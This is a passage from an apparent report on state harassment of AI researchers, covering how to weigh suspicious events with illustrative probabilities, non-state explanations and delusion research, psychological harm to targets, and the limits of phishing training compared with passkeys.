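
Besides attribution, a legal claim requires that the state broke an obligation. Lawyers disagree about whether peacetime spying alone breaks one, though sending agents to operate secretly in another country arguably violates that country's sovereignty. The woman in the car could not bring this claim herself, because it would belong to the United States, which might prefer not to make it.

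### Why a government may keep the answer to itself

The best evidence that a state directed harassment often comes from an intercepted message or an informant, and publishing it can mean losing the source. When the FBI blamed North Korea in December 2014 for hacking Sony Pictures, it released so little evidence that many independent experts doubted the attribution. The New York Times reported the following month that American intelligence had already had access to North Korean networks, which would explain both the government's certainty and its reluctance to say more.

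Investigators also keep quiet while a case is active. The FBI intercepted forged papers on their way to D'iu, and a public warning then would have alerted his handlers. The Justice Department disclosed his arrest nearly three weeks after it happened. Wong also states that he left out facts he knew, because he only had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. The FBI may therefore know who the handlers are and have chosen not to name them, but the published documents are also consistent with Rozhavsky's statement having gone further than the evidence.

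Diplomacy also affects whether a government publicly accuses another. An accusation puts the government under pressure to respond, perhaps with sanctions or expulsions, and it may not want that pressure just before a summit or a prisoner exchange. It may also have received the decisive evidence from an ally that forbids publication.

All this makes official silence hard for a researcher to interpret. If an agency has identified her harasser but can't tell her how it did so, it behaves much like an agency that has found nothing.

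## How a researcher can judge a run of suspicious events

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds purchases she didn't make on her bank statement. In the same week, her email provider locks her out of her account, and someone rings her twice at night and hangs up. She has to decide how to interpret these events long before any investigator could tell her who was responsible.

All three events are common. Criminals buy stolen card numbers in bulk, providers lock accounts when someone tries an old leaked password, and automated dialling systems often ring and hang up. If ordinary people average four such events a year, scattered at random, about 6 per cent of them will have three or more in at least one calendar month that year. Real events probably cluster more than that, because a single break-in at an online shop can expose a customer's card number, password and phone number.

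A state that wants to frighten the engineer needs her to notice the harassment, but it benefits if her bank, her colleagues and the police see only fraud and wrong numbers. So an ordinary explanation for every event doesn't rule out a state.

Fear also changes what a researcher notices. After reading about the charges against Igor D'iu, she may start looking at parked cars she would have walked past a month earlier. She may then search her memory and find a strange call in March and a missing parcel in May. Hardly anyone keeps a list of the days when nothing odd happened, so she has little to compare these events with.

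### A calculation with invented numbers

Nobody knows what share of AI researchers states target, so the numbers in this example are invented. If states target 1 per cent of 10,000 staff in a year, 100 people are targets. A cluster of odd events happens to 80 per cent of them, but to only 5 per cent of the other 9,900. That makes 80 targets and 495 other people with a cluster, so the chance that a person with a cluster is a target is 80 in 575, or about 14 per cent.

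The engineer's chance of being a target is only 14 per cent because untargeted people far outnumber targets and so account for most of the people with clusters. Many people would guess closer to 80 per cent, which is the share of targets who have clusters, when she needs the share of people with clusters who are targets. Still, 14 per cent is fourteen times the rate she started with, which is enough to justify changing her passwords.

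Suppose her email provider then warns her that government-backed hackers may be trying to get into her account. If half of all targets get such a warning in a year and 1 per cent of other people do, a target is 50 times as likely to get one. Among people with a cluster, 40 of the 80 targets and about 5 of the 495 others would get a warning. The chance that she is a target therefore rises to 40 in 45, or about 89 per cent.

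The result depends heavily on the starting rate, which is the number that she is least able to check:

| Share of staff whom states target in a year | Chance after a cluster | Chance after a cluster and a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 44% |
| 1% | 14% | 89% |
| 5% | 46% | 98% |

If the researcher receives no warning, that is only modestly reassuring. If the starting rate is 1 per cent, 40 targets and about 490 other people would have a cluster but no warning, so her chance of being a target would fall from 14 to about 8 per cent.

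Multiplying by 50 assumes independence, meaning that people with a cluster are no likelier than others to get a warning, both among targets and among people no state is targeting. This assumption could easily be wrong. A criminal gang working through a list of stolen passwords might cause the lockouts and also trigger the provider's warning, particularly if it rents the same servers as a state's hackers. If 10 per cent of the 495 untargeted people got a warning for this reason, there would be about 50 of them alongside the 40 targets, and the engineer's chance of being a target would be 45 per cent instead of 89.

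The warning and the cluster are also not independent if the warning came first and prompted her to look for odd events. Of the 9,900 untargeted people, 99 get a warning. If half of those could then find a cluster by searching their memories, there are again about 50 false alarms, and the chance that she is a target is 45 per cent. It therefore matters whether she wrote the odd events down before the warning or remembered them afterwards.

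### What a provider's warning is worth

Google has warned users about suspected government-backed attacks since 2012, and Apple has notified people it believes have been targeted with mercenary spyware since 2021. Unlike the user, these companies see attacks on millions of accounts and can recognise a group's methods. But they don't appear to publish how often their warnings are wrong, so the true figure could be well above or below 50.

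The engineer should also check that the warning is real, since hackers send fake ones, as they did to Mehmet Tohti. She can type the provider's address into her browser and look for the notice in her account, without clicking any link in the message. An ordinary alert about a new sign-in is much weaker evidence, because signing in on a new phone can trigger one.

A genuine warning usually means that someone tried to get into the account, though they may not have succeeded. Google sends its warnings in batches to keep hackers from working out how it caught them, so a warning the day after a strange phone call may concern an email from weeks before. The 89 per cent is therefore the chance that a state has targeted her in some way, quite possibly just to read her email, rather than the chance that the night-time caller works for a government.

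### Criminals, stalkers, activists and employers

Most of the 495 people in the example have had bad luck, but some will have an enemy who isn't a state, such as a former partner or another obsessive individual. *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)* (Sheridan, James and Roth, 2020) cites conservative estimates that 8 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men are stalked at some point in their lives. At those rates, a company with 600 women and 1,400 men would employ about 76 people who are stalked at some point in their lives. *Haunted people syndrome revisited* (Lange, Houran and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 175 studies in which 80 per cent of victims knew who their stalker was. A former partner may know the engineer's old passwords, her mother's phone number and where she has coffee without any surveillance.

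Criminals can be as frightening as a state, and the case of Allison Nixon shows how easily a target could mistake one for the other. Nixon is chief research officer at Unit 221B, an American company that investigates cybercrime. In April 2024, someone using the names "Waifu" and "Judische" began posting death threats against her on Telegram and Discord, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers made death threats against this security researcher. Big mistake* (2026). Others joined in, and somebody shared AI-generated nude images of her. She couldn't think why she had been targeted, since she was not investigating Waifu at the time.

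Nixon could hardly have guessed the likely explanation. Waifu's group had obtained more than 50 billion AT&T call records, including those of FBI agents. Nixon and other researchers think the hackers worked out which numbers belonged to agents and found hers in those agents' call records. Members of the group then alternated threats with invitations to talk, apparently to learn what the authorities knew. They also questioned other researchers about her and gave them the names of other Canadian criminals as false leads.

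Prosecutors say Waifu was Connor Moucka, a 25-year-old who lived with his grandfather in Ontario, although stolen phone records, a coordinated campaign and planted clues all sound like the work of an intelligence service. Fortune's *Unlikely trio linked to hack of AT&T data attempt to sell it* (2025) reports that American prosecutors were so worried by his violent threats that they urged Canada to arrest him. He later pleaded guilty to four counts of fraud, identity theft and conspiracy, according to the US Department of Justice's *Canadian man pleads guilty hacking US cloud storage provider*. None of the four was for threatening Nixon. One of his associates, an American soldier, got 70 months in prison in September 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reports. Someone who learned the soldier's job first might have taken it as proof that a government was involved.

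The violence of the threats was also poor evidence that a state was behind them. A cybercrime researcher told MIT Technology Review that Russia, China and North Korea limit how far they will go, while Moucka's subculture of young hackers does not.

Threats like these are fairly common in Nixon's line of work. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. Of the researchers, 31 per cent said criminals had threatened them and 52 per cent had received legal threats. In the whole sample, 25 people reported threats of violence, but only six found them credible, and the FBI had warned four of those six that the threat was credible. A few respondents said their most worrying threats came from states. The sample was not random, and people who had received threats may have been keener to answer. Most AI researchers don't investigate criminals, so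 the figures apply best to those who secure models or track their misuse.

Opposition to AI is another possible motive. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb over the fence of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder, and he has pleaded not guilty. They say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), they allege that he had written against AI companies and carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis.

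The reports on Moreno-Gama mention no foreign government, although the FBI says it found a list of home addresses in D'iu's notebook, which might suggest professional surveillance. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police were looking for a young woman who might have helped Moreno-Gama. She had called his hotel to request a late checkout. Two days after the petrol bomb, police arrested two other people over a suspected shot from a car passing Altman's house. No public evidence connects the suspects in the two attacks, though the timing might suggest a single campaign.

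Feiner's *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* notes that the vast majority of protest against AI is peaceful, and that PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of frontier models, condemned the attack on Altman. Opponents of AI who do turn to intimidation often want people to know why. In Indianapolis, for example, someone fired 13 shots at the door of a councilman who had supported a data centre and left a note that read "No Data Centers".

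The engineer's employer may also be behind some of the events. Many AI companies watch for staff who might leak or steal, so a sudden lockout, a request to hand in a laptop or a colleague's odd questions may mean that the company's security team is looking into a file she downloaded. Colleagues can spy too. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that a former OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television. Whoever found it might well have first suspected a foreign intelligence service.

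### When the belief is false

Some people who feel hunted have a persecutory delusion, a fixed false belief that others are deliberately harming or following them. The best-known study of people who report stalking by organised groups is Sheridan and James (2015), *Complaints of group-stalking (‘gang-stalking’)*. Self-described stalking victims filled in an anonymous online questionnaire, and 1,040 met the researchers' definition of stalking. Of these, 128 (12.3 per cent) reported being stalked by a group. The researchers compared them with 128 randomly chosen people who reported a single stalker. They judged all 128 group cases likely to be delusional, compared with five (3.9 per cent) of the single-stalker cases.

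Respondents who reported group stalking also had more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress, and more trouble at work and in their social lives, so their distress was real even if no group was stalking them.

The finding that every case was probably delusional should be treated with caution. Respondents chose to take part, and because they were anonymous, the researchers could not check their stories with the police. Lange and colleagues, including Sheridan, reanalysed the data and listed reasons for regarding such accounts as delusional: the person usually can't name a ringleader, has no evidence of who is behind the harassment, and shows symptoms of depression and trauma. But all of this could also be true of someone harassed by a competent intelligence service. If the original researchers relied on the same signs, they might have classified a real target as deluded.

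The sample was also too small to rule out rare real cases. Even if the researchers judged every case correctly and the 128 people were a random sample, as many as about 2 per cent of such reports could be true. The respondents also came from the general public, very few of whom know anything a foreign government would pay for. The study is therefore strong evidence that most people who report group stalking are mistaken, but weaker evidence that an engineer with access to model weights would be mistaken in reporting it.

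The later study by Sheridan and colleagues analysed 50 accounts that people had posted online. Nearly all the writers (94 per cent) said that others followed or watched them, 38 per cent reported hacking and 34 per cent reported secret entry to their homes. States sometimes do these things. But 40 per cent of the writers also described mind control, 26 per cent described voices transmitted into their skulls and 24 per cent described implanted devices. Many thought the police, their neighbours, their doctors or their families were taking part.

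It helps to count the supposed participants, because surveillance costs money. One writer described being watched by at least 50 people on the way to and from work. D'iu allegedly received $45,000 for a few months' work, so 50 people on the same terms would cost more than $2 million. A government might spend that on only a handful of people in the world.

However, a story can sound mad and still be true. In the 1970s and 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, broke into dissidents' flats and moved their belongings around, partly so that nobody would believe the dissidents when they described it. If a Palantir employee had told her friends last summer about a Russian agent disguised as a food delivery driver, they might have worried about her, but prosecutors now allege that there was such an agent.

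### Two errors and one response

If a manager dismisses the concerns of a researcher who really is a target, a hostile state keeps its access to her accounts and she learns not to report the next incident. Evidence may also disappear, since companies delete old login records and camera footage.

Confirming a false belief can do serious damage too. The person may cut off friends, spend her savings on trying to escape, or accuse a Chinese colleague of spying. Sheridan and colleagues suggest that websites for people who believe that groups are stalking them act as echo chambers, which would make this worse. Serious violence appears to be rare, but 16 per cent of the 50 accounts contained expressions of hatred or violent tendencies. The same article cites four men who believed that groups were stalking them and who killed 28 people between them.

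The engineer and her manager can act sensibly without settling the question. The engineer can start by recording each event on the day it happens, with the time, the original message or number plate, and any ordinary explanation she can think of. A full plate number lets her check whether the same car has come back, while "a silver car" is nearly useless. She should decide beforehand what counts as odd and spend only a few minutes a day on the log, because hours of watching the street will produce more sightings and more fear.

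She can secure her accounts straight away, since that helps against criminals and former partners as well as states. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a check of her devices costs $1,000 and would save a real target $50,000 worth of harm. The check is worth doing if the chance that she is a target is above 2 per cent, so a 14 per cent chance easily justifies it. Publicly naming a government or accusing a colleague would be hard to take back, and a 14 per cent chance is too low to justify either.

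Someone else should then test the evidence, ideally a person who can see records she can't and who hasn't yet heard her theory. Her bank may know that the thief also used the cards of 400 other customers of the same shop, which would make the fraud very weak evidence that she was targeted. Her employer's security team can say whether the lockout affected the whole floor. But the employer may itself be the cause, or may want to protect its reputation, so she may need an outside specialist. Experts also need others to test their evidence. Nixon and another researcher checked their clues with others before they gave Moucka's name to the FBI. That was wise, because his group had planted many false leads.

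It is best to agree in advance what result would count against the theory. A researcher can't learn anything from having her device checked if she would take even a clean result as proof of skilled hackers. Someone with a delusion may well reject a reassuring result, and repeating the test probably won't help. That is a reason to involve a doctor. If a genuine warning from a service provider arrives later, it still deserves a look, because people with delusions can also have real enemies.

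Care should start at the same time as the checks, whatever their results. In *Security without Safety*, Anstis (2026) studied exiled queer women activists whom governments had targeted with spyware, phishing and smears. These women needed support whether or not anyone doubted them. Anstis argues that technical defences do not address the psychological and social harm, and proposes a duty of care that goes beyond digital security.

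If a company sends only the people it disbelieves to a counsellor, staff will take the offer as an insult. In 28 per cent of the online accounts, the writers resented being treated as crazy or paranoid. A manager can honestly say, "I don't know who is doing this, but I can see you haven't been sleeping, and I'd like to help with that while we check." The manager should get urgent help if an engineer talks about suicide, weapons or striking first, whether or not someone is following her.

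## Psychological harm to targets and their families

An engineer who believes a foreign government is targeting her may have trouble sleeping long before anyone establishes whether she is right. There appears to be no study of how such harassment affects AI researchers. Surveys of people in the field mostly cover their opinions about AI, and the public record of the alleged surveillance of Palantir's staff contains little about harm beyond one employee's distress after the car chase.

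Three-quarters of the security researchers and journalists in Doe and Whittaker's survey had received at least one threat because of their work. In March 2026, CITR, a coalition of independent technology researchers, warned of more smear campaigns, intimidation and doxxing (publishing someone's home address or other private details), and of the trauma that can follow. CITR is an interested party, and its warning was not a measurement of harm. The closest measurements of such harm concern stalking victims, exiles, scientists who faced public abuse, victims of identity theft and East German dissidents.

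### How this kind of harassment does harm

Harassment wears people down partly because they can't predict it. If a silent phone call comes one week and a strange car the next, the target never knows when she can relax. She may become hypervigilant, constantly scanning for danger, which is tiring even on days when nothing happens. Citizen Lab's *No Escape* (2024), a study of women whom governments had targeted in exile, describes a Syrian journalist in Britain, "Fatima" (a pseudonym), who came to suspect every email and online contact. Facing several kinds of harassment probably adds to the strain. Storey, Pina and Williams (2023), in *The Impact of Stalking and Its Predictors*, found that victims who had faced more types of stalking reported more kinds of harm, though this explained only 11 per cent of the variation between them.

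Some targets develop post-traumatic stress, in which a person relives a frightening event in flashbacks or nightmares, avoids anything that recalls it and stays on edge for months or years. Doctors normally diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) only after an event that involved actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. A target worn down by phone calls and rumours could therefore have most of the symptoms without qualifying for the diagnosis.

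Loss of privacy is hard to reverse. A thief who has read a researcher's medical letters still knows what was in them after she changes her password. A woman from Bahrain whose device had been hacked told Citizen Lab, "I felt completely exposed, I felt naked", and she felt watched all day even in exile. An Azerbaijani journalist in the United States heard breathing on calls to contacts at home and took it as a deliberate signal that someone was listening. The interviewers didn't test the line, but the sound would have frightened her even if it was only interference.

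When a target doesn't know who is responsible, she may start to suspect the people around her. "Arwa", a Yemeni activist in the European Union, became careful about her friendships because any new acquaintance might be working for the regime. An AI researcher might come to suspect colleagues, particularly those from the country she fears. However, some evidence counts against the idea that anonymity makes the harm worse. *Victims of Known and Unknown Cyberstalkers*, an Italian survey, compared 115 people whose online stalker was a stranger with 127 who knew theirs. Those who knew the stalker more often reported tiredness, sadness and a lack of trust in others. Betrayal by a friend or partner may explain the difference, and the survey did not cover harassment by states.

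A target who asks for help may not be believed, because an accurate account of covert harassment can sound like a persecutory delusion. *How to deal with the past?*, an article on trauma in Eastern Europe, reports that former political prisoners in East Germany who felt that others recognised them as victims had fewer symptoms. This may be because disbelief itself does harm, but people with milder symptoms may also find it easier to win recognition.

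Targets also suffer guilt over their relatives. Al-Jizawi, Anstis and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological and Emotional War*, cite a survey in which 69 of 102 exiled Iranian journalists said the government had questioned, harassed or threatened a relative. They also describe an Iranian engineer in the United States whom officials tried to recruit as a spy by threatening his sister. An engineer in that position may endanger his sister by refusing or his colleagues by agreeing. Such a choice could cause moral injury, the lasting distress of having done, or failed to prevent, something one believes is deeply wrong. Researchers don't seem to have measured moral injury in targets of state harassment, so this is conjecture.

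### Stalking victims and their children

In 1997, the Australian psychiatrists Michele Pathé and Paul Mullen published the best-known figures on stalking, from a questionnaire given to 100 victims. Of these, 37 per cent met the criteria for PTSD, 55 per cent had flashbacks or intrusive memories, and 24 per cent had considered or attempted suicide. The proportions among all stalking victims are probably lower, because people with severe symptoms are more likely to end up in a psychiatric study.

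Across the later studies that Storey and colleagues review, 44 to 88 per cent of victims reported anxiety, 26 to 35 per cent reported depression and 2 to 39 per cent moved home. Much of this variation probably comes from how researchers recruited victims, finding some through clinics or the courts and others among students or the general public.

Storey and colleagues then examined 258 cases from the 2018 records of Britain's National Stalking Helpline. In 91.5 per cent of them, the victim mentioned some psychological effect. The callers were already seeking help, so this figure may not apply to stalking victims in general. Helpline staff recorded what callers volunteered and didn't diagnose anyone, so the figure probably includes ordinary fear along with serious illness, and it could miss problems that nobody asked about.

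Many stalkers are former partners, and some of their victims' distress may come from violence in the old relationship. An AI researcher has no such history with a foreign intelligence service. But the service has far more money than a former partner, and a restraining order would not deter it.

Stalking harms families too. In 35.3 per cent of the helpline cases, it had affected someone other than the victim, such as a child or a friend. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) Symptoms in Secondary Stalked Children*, a Danish pilot study of stalking survivors' children, found that 56 per cent met the criteria for PTSD, including 85 per cent of the schoolchildren. The sample was small and the measures differed between age groups, so these percentages can't be generalised to other families. But the study makes it plausible that a researcher's children would suffer even if no one approached them.

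### Exiles

Studies of exiles are closer to the case of AI researchers in one respect, because the suspected harasser is a state. Al-Jizawi and colleagues interviewed 18 activists and dissidents in Canada in 2020 and 2021 about hacking, smears and online threats. "Ali", who had come from Saudi Arabia to study, began campaigning after the Saudi authorities detained his sibling. He said that when the online abuse started, he couldn't think, sleep, eat or make decisions properly. Two Yemenis described feeling "paranoid all the time" or "emotionally numb", but a Syrian said the attacks had made them "fiercer".

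These interviews are good evidence that people experience such harm and of how it feels. They can't establish how common the harm is or how much of it the harassment caused, because the researchers had no comparison group and did not check the attacks technically, and some participants had also fled persecution.

Citizen Lab's later study was larger, with 85 women from 24 countries, but it also relied on interviews. The women described career setbacks, isolation, damaged relationships and trauma, and many had received sexual threats. Someone hacked the computer of one woman, Arwa, and leaked wedding photographs in which she wasn't wearing a headscarf. Strangers threatened to rape her, and her extended family urged her to give up activism to protect the family's honour. A leak can therefore lead the people a target would normally rely on to add to the pressure on her.

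Churchill, in the South China Morning Post, describes Ilshat Hassan, a Uyghur whose IT job in Virginia is closer to an AI engineer's. Hassan received threats over his advocacy and considered buying a gun to protect his family. His wife objected, and he dropped the idea because they both feared he might one day use the gun on himself.

Many exiles had lost their homes, careers and daily contact with their families before the attacks began. Most AI researchers have a good salary and an employer with an interest in protecting them, so the attacks might harm them less on average. A researcher on a temporary visa with parents in Tehran would have more in common with the exiles.

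### Scientists under attack and victims of fraud

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the emergency physician Regina Royan and colleagues surveyed 359 physicians and scientists. AuntMinnie's *Online physician harassment spiked during COVID-19* reports that 66 per cent had experienced online harassment, compared with 23 per cent in a pre-pandemic survey. The earlier survey covered physicians and asked about personal attacks over their public health advocacy, so the size of the increase is uncertain. In a 2023 survey by the campaign group Global Witness, about four in ten climate scientists reported online abuse. These figures do not measure how the abuse affected its targets.

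There is less evidence on the effects. johansen.se's *Death threats, phone tapping and stalking*, an article about a study of academics who had received abuse, mentions anxiety, depression, PTSD, suicidal thoughts and hospital stays. One academic could no longer go walking alone. These accounts show how serious the harm can become, but they come from people who had been abused, so we can't use them to estimate how common such harm is among scientists in general.

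Public abuse may be easier to bear than covert harassment because colleagues will believe the target. A virologist, for example, can show them the death threats in her inbox.

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics surveys large random samples of Americans about identity theft, which avoids relying on volunteers. In its 2012 survey, roughly a third of victims reported moderate or severe distress. Severe distress was far more common among victims who had spent months sorting out the damage than among those who had needed a day. Much identity theft ends when the bank refunds the money. A state that kept opening new loans in a researcher's name would presumably cause prolonged trouble, but as far as is known, the survey did not cover anyone in that situation.

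### The Stasi's "decomposition"

Investigators rarely find proof that a state wanted to cause psychological damage, but East Germany's Stasi put that aim in writing. Its Directive 1/76, issued in 1976, describes a method called *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"). BStU's *Die Methoden der Stasi*, a teaching sheet from the agency that kept the Stasi's files, reprints the relevant passages. Officers were to arrange failures in people's work and social lives "to undermine the self-confidence of individuals". They were also to ruin reputations by mixing checkable facts with plausible falsehoods that nobody could refute.

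The Stasi used decomposition mainly when an arrest would have been politically awkward, according to *Richtlinie Nr. 1/76*, a page on the Stasi records archive's Stasi-Mediathek. East Germany's leaders cared about their international reputation, and a whispering campaign attracted less attention than a trial. Each operation required a detailed plan and a senior official's approval. A government that can't arrest a researcher in California might use such methods for similar reasons.

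Targets saw only the results, such as a promotion that fell through or friends who kept their distance. *Specific challenges of researching stress in the context of quiet political repression* describes the measures as anonymous and tailored to the individual. Employers, teachers and a large network of informers helped carry them out, so it was hard to know whom to trust. In *Long-term psychobiological stress responses following soft political repression*, Marheinecke, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) quote a person who said that after they applied to leave the country, there was always another car nearby wherever they parked, and their children were constantly harassed at school.

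For *Observed, pursued, disintegrated* (2007), Spitzer, Ulrich and colleagues gave standardised psychiatric interviews to 74 people whom the East German state had persecuted without prosecuting them. They found at least one mental disorder in 60 per cent. Over their lifetimes, 38 per cent had suffered from depression or another mood disorder and 23 per cent from an anxiety disorder. The overall rate was higher than in the general population and similar to that among former political prisoners, although the prisoners had more anxiety and PTSD.

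A health survey of randomly chosen Leipzig residents suggests much milder harm. *The impact of political marginalization in the former German Democratic Republic* (McLaren, Fleischer and colleagues, 2025) used the survey to compare 230 people who reported political persecution or disadvantage in East Germany with 230 others of similar age and gender. Men who reported such treatment scored 0.6 points higher for anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21. Women who reported it scored 2.1 points lower for life satisfaction on a scale from 5 to 35. There was no clear difference in women's anxiety or men's life satisfaction.

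The two studies differ in whom they counted as well as how they found participants. McLaren and colleagues included anyone who had been disadvantaged because of their convictions, for example by being refused a university place. Spitzer and colleagues studied people who had experienced surveillance and deliberate sabotage of their careers. Measures of life satisfaction may also miss some harm. The political scientists Sergeeva and Kamalov surveyed more than 2,500 Russian emigrants in 2022. Stanford FSI's article on their work, *Transnational Repression, Discrimination, and Well-Being Among Russian Emigrants*, describes the threat of repression as something that could make people less happy without changing how satisfied they are with life.

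Still, some of the gap probably arises because people who suffer severe harm are more likely to volunteer for studies. Suppose 10 per cent of 1,000 targets suffer severe harm. If 40 per cent of those 100 answer an advertisement for a study, but only 10 per cent of the other 900 do, the sample will contain 40 people with severe harm and 90 without. The rate of severe harm in the sample will be 31 per cent, about three times the true rate.

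Studies can also understate harm when the most distressed people do not take part. Marheinecke and colleagues compared 49 targets of covert repression with 51 other former East Germans, more than thirty years after the events. In earlier work on the same people, the targets had more symptoms of anxiety, depression and trauma. The researchers then gave participants a stress test that combined a mock job interview with mental arithmetic. The targets reported feeling more stressed than the others, but their heart rates and levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not differ. But 20 of the 49 targets did not take the test, compared with four of the 51 others, and those 20 were much more distressed than the targets who took it. Several people told the researchers that the bare basement room reminded them of Stasi interrogations.

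It is unclear why some targets recovered and others didn't. Marheinecke and colleagues suggest that active opponents of the regime may have coped better because they expected reprisals and saw them as part of their resistance, while people who didn't know why the state had picked them felt more self-doubt and shame. If that is right, an engineer who joined an AI company for the interesting work might cope worse than a dissident. But she has one large advantage over the East Germans, because her doctor, employer and local police don't answer to the government harassing her.

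### Effects on research and speech

Some targets respond by saying less. Fatima stopped writing about Syria when she realised that it brought more attacks, and if she does write about it now, she publishes only in English. Others carry on, such as a Tibetan activist in Canada who told Al-Jizawi and colleagues that the attacks had changed their campaigning but would not stop it.

The Story Exchange reports a survey of women in public roles in which 41 per cent of respondents, and 45 per cent of the journalists, said they censored themselves to avoid further abuse. The survey covered abuse from any source, so it doesn't isolate the effect of states. Surveys of people who still speak in public may also understate how many people abuse has silenced, because they miss those who have stopped.

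Harassment also takes time away from work. One academic said of managing the abuse, "It just takes all of your time and energy", and some other participants in that study went on long-term sick leave. In the stalking studies that Storey and colleagues review, 4 to 53 per cent of victims missed work or classes, or stopped attending altogether.

The evidence that people leave their field is thinner. Some of the abused academics left their jobs, and AoIR (2025), a guide for people who study the internet, lists job loss among the documented harms of risky research. But someone who leaves a job may well continue the same research elsewhere. No AI researcher is publicly known to have quit because of harassment by a state. Such a case would be easy to miss, since AI staff change jobs often and a frightened person may give another reason for leaving.

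How harassment would affect AI research is mostly guesswork. A policy analyst might drop a chapter on export controls or stop talking to reporters. An engineer might ask to leave a project that gives her access to model weights. Any of these decisions could suit a hostile government, even if it obtained no documents.

The damage could also spread to people nobody meant to silence. Meron Estefanos, a Swedish-Eritrean activist, noticed that foreign journalists who interviewed her seemed less willing to cover Eritrea after trolls attacked them. An AI researcher's co-authors might react the same way.

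## Security training and account protection

Employers usually respond to phishing with training, which aims to make people harder to deceive. Technical protection limits what an attacker gains when someone is deceived, and the evidence for it is much better. Neither helps with a stranger outside the house or police officers at a parent's door.

### The San Diego phishing study

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) reports the best test of training. UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly rounds between January and October 2023.

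The organisation randomly assigned its staff to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked on the link in a fake email immediately saw a training page. Some pages were plain text and others interactive, and some gave general advice while others analysed the fake email itself. People in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error message.

Training reduced clicking on fake emails by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to clicking on the vacation email, with rates of 31.0 per cent in the untrained group and between 29.9 and 32.0 per cent in the trained groups. By the end, 56 per cent of staff had clicked at least once, and hundreds had avoided seven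 fake emails before falling for the eighth.

The staff also had to take a security course every year. People who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue to retake it.

One reason for the small effect is that few staff read the training pages through. They completed only 24 per cent of the sessions, and more than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. People who had completed an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to fall for a later email than people who had started one and given up. Ho and colleagues think this is partly because interactive lessons teach something, since completing a plain page brought no such benefit. But an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish, so the people who finish one may already be more careful.

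An earlier study of 14,000 employees found no benefit from training and some sign of harm, although *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) notes that the study didn't test mandatory training. In a smaller follow-up by the same team, trained staff did no better than people who had only received an email warning them about the consequences of failing, so a short reminder may work as well as training.

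These results are discouraging for anyone facing targeted attacks. If hackers write to ten people on one team, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 89 per cent. Training that lowers each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points reduces this to 87 per cent.

Hospital staff are not AI engineers, and clicking on a link is less serious than handing over a password. The fake emails were also much cruder than the weeks of friendly correspondence that deceived Keir Giles, even though he knew more about Russian hackers than any annual course teaches.

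The best reason to train staff may be that they would then report suspicious messages more often, but the study did not measure whether they do. Someone who asks colleagues about a suspicious message, as Alex Engler did about the fake Lynne Parker, can protect everyone else who gets it.

### Why passkeys resist false login pages

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The user's device creates the pair, gives the public key to the website and keeps the private key secret. When the user signs in, the website sends a random challenge. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, the device signs the challenge with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A hardware security key is a small separate device that stores the private key and signs challenges in the same way.

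A passkey works only on the website it was created for. The browser checks the page's address, so a Google passkey will not work on a lookalike page, even if the user is fooled. By contrast, a person can type a password and a one-time code into any page, and the fake Microsoft page used against AI policy experts passed both on to the real site.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has become much more confident in passkeys. In January 2025, Whitehouse, David C and James L wrote in *Passkeys* that the NCSC wasn't yet ready to recommend them for every service, partly because websites and devices handled them inconsistently. They also noted that signing in to Microsoft took 8 seconds on average with a passkey and 69 with a password and second factor. By April 2026, the NCSC had decided to recommend passkeys wherever a service supports them. Its *Passkeys are more secure than traditional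 ways to log in* (2026) calls all the older methods that combine a password with a code or phone prompt "inherently phishable", and rates passkeys as at least as secure as those methods against every common attack on logins.

The evidence for passkeys comes mainly from how they work and from attempts to break them, rather than from a trial like the one in San Diego. Berladskyy and Aßmuth built two successful attacks in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (2026). One used a corrupted device that generated keys the attacker already knew. The other required changing the victim's browser to trust a false website and intercepting her internet traffic. Both took substantial effort, and they concluded that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true". The first attack is a good reason to buy security keys from the manufacturer and refuse free ones at conferences.

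Hardware keys are somewhat safer than passkeys that a phone copies to the cloud, because someone who breaks into the cloud account may get the passkeys too. CISA, the American cyber security agency, ranks hardware keys first in its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) and calls passkeys "an acceptable alternative". For most researchers, replacing texted codes with either method matters much more than which of the two they choose.

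### What passkeys leave open

An attacker who can't get past the login may claim to have lost the device and ask to reset the account. Whitehouse and colleagues expect attackers to exploit account recovery more often as passkeys spread. A passkey also adds little protection if the website still accepts the old password and a texted code.

App-specific passwords, like the one Giles handed over, skip the second login step. Giving an outside app permission to read someone's mail can have the same effect, and the hackers Citizen Lab calls SEQUIN CARP tried to obtain such permission. Malicious software on a laptop can copy the session cookie after a secure login, so a passkey would not have helped anyone who opened the file that hackers sent to OpenAI staff in 2024.

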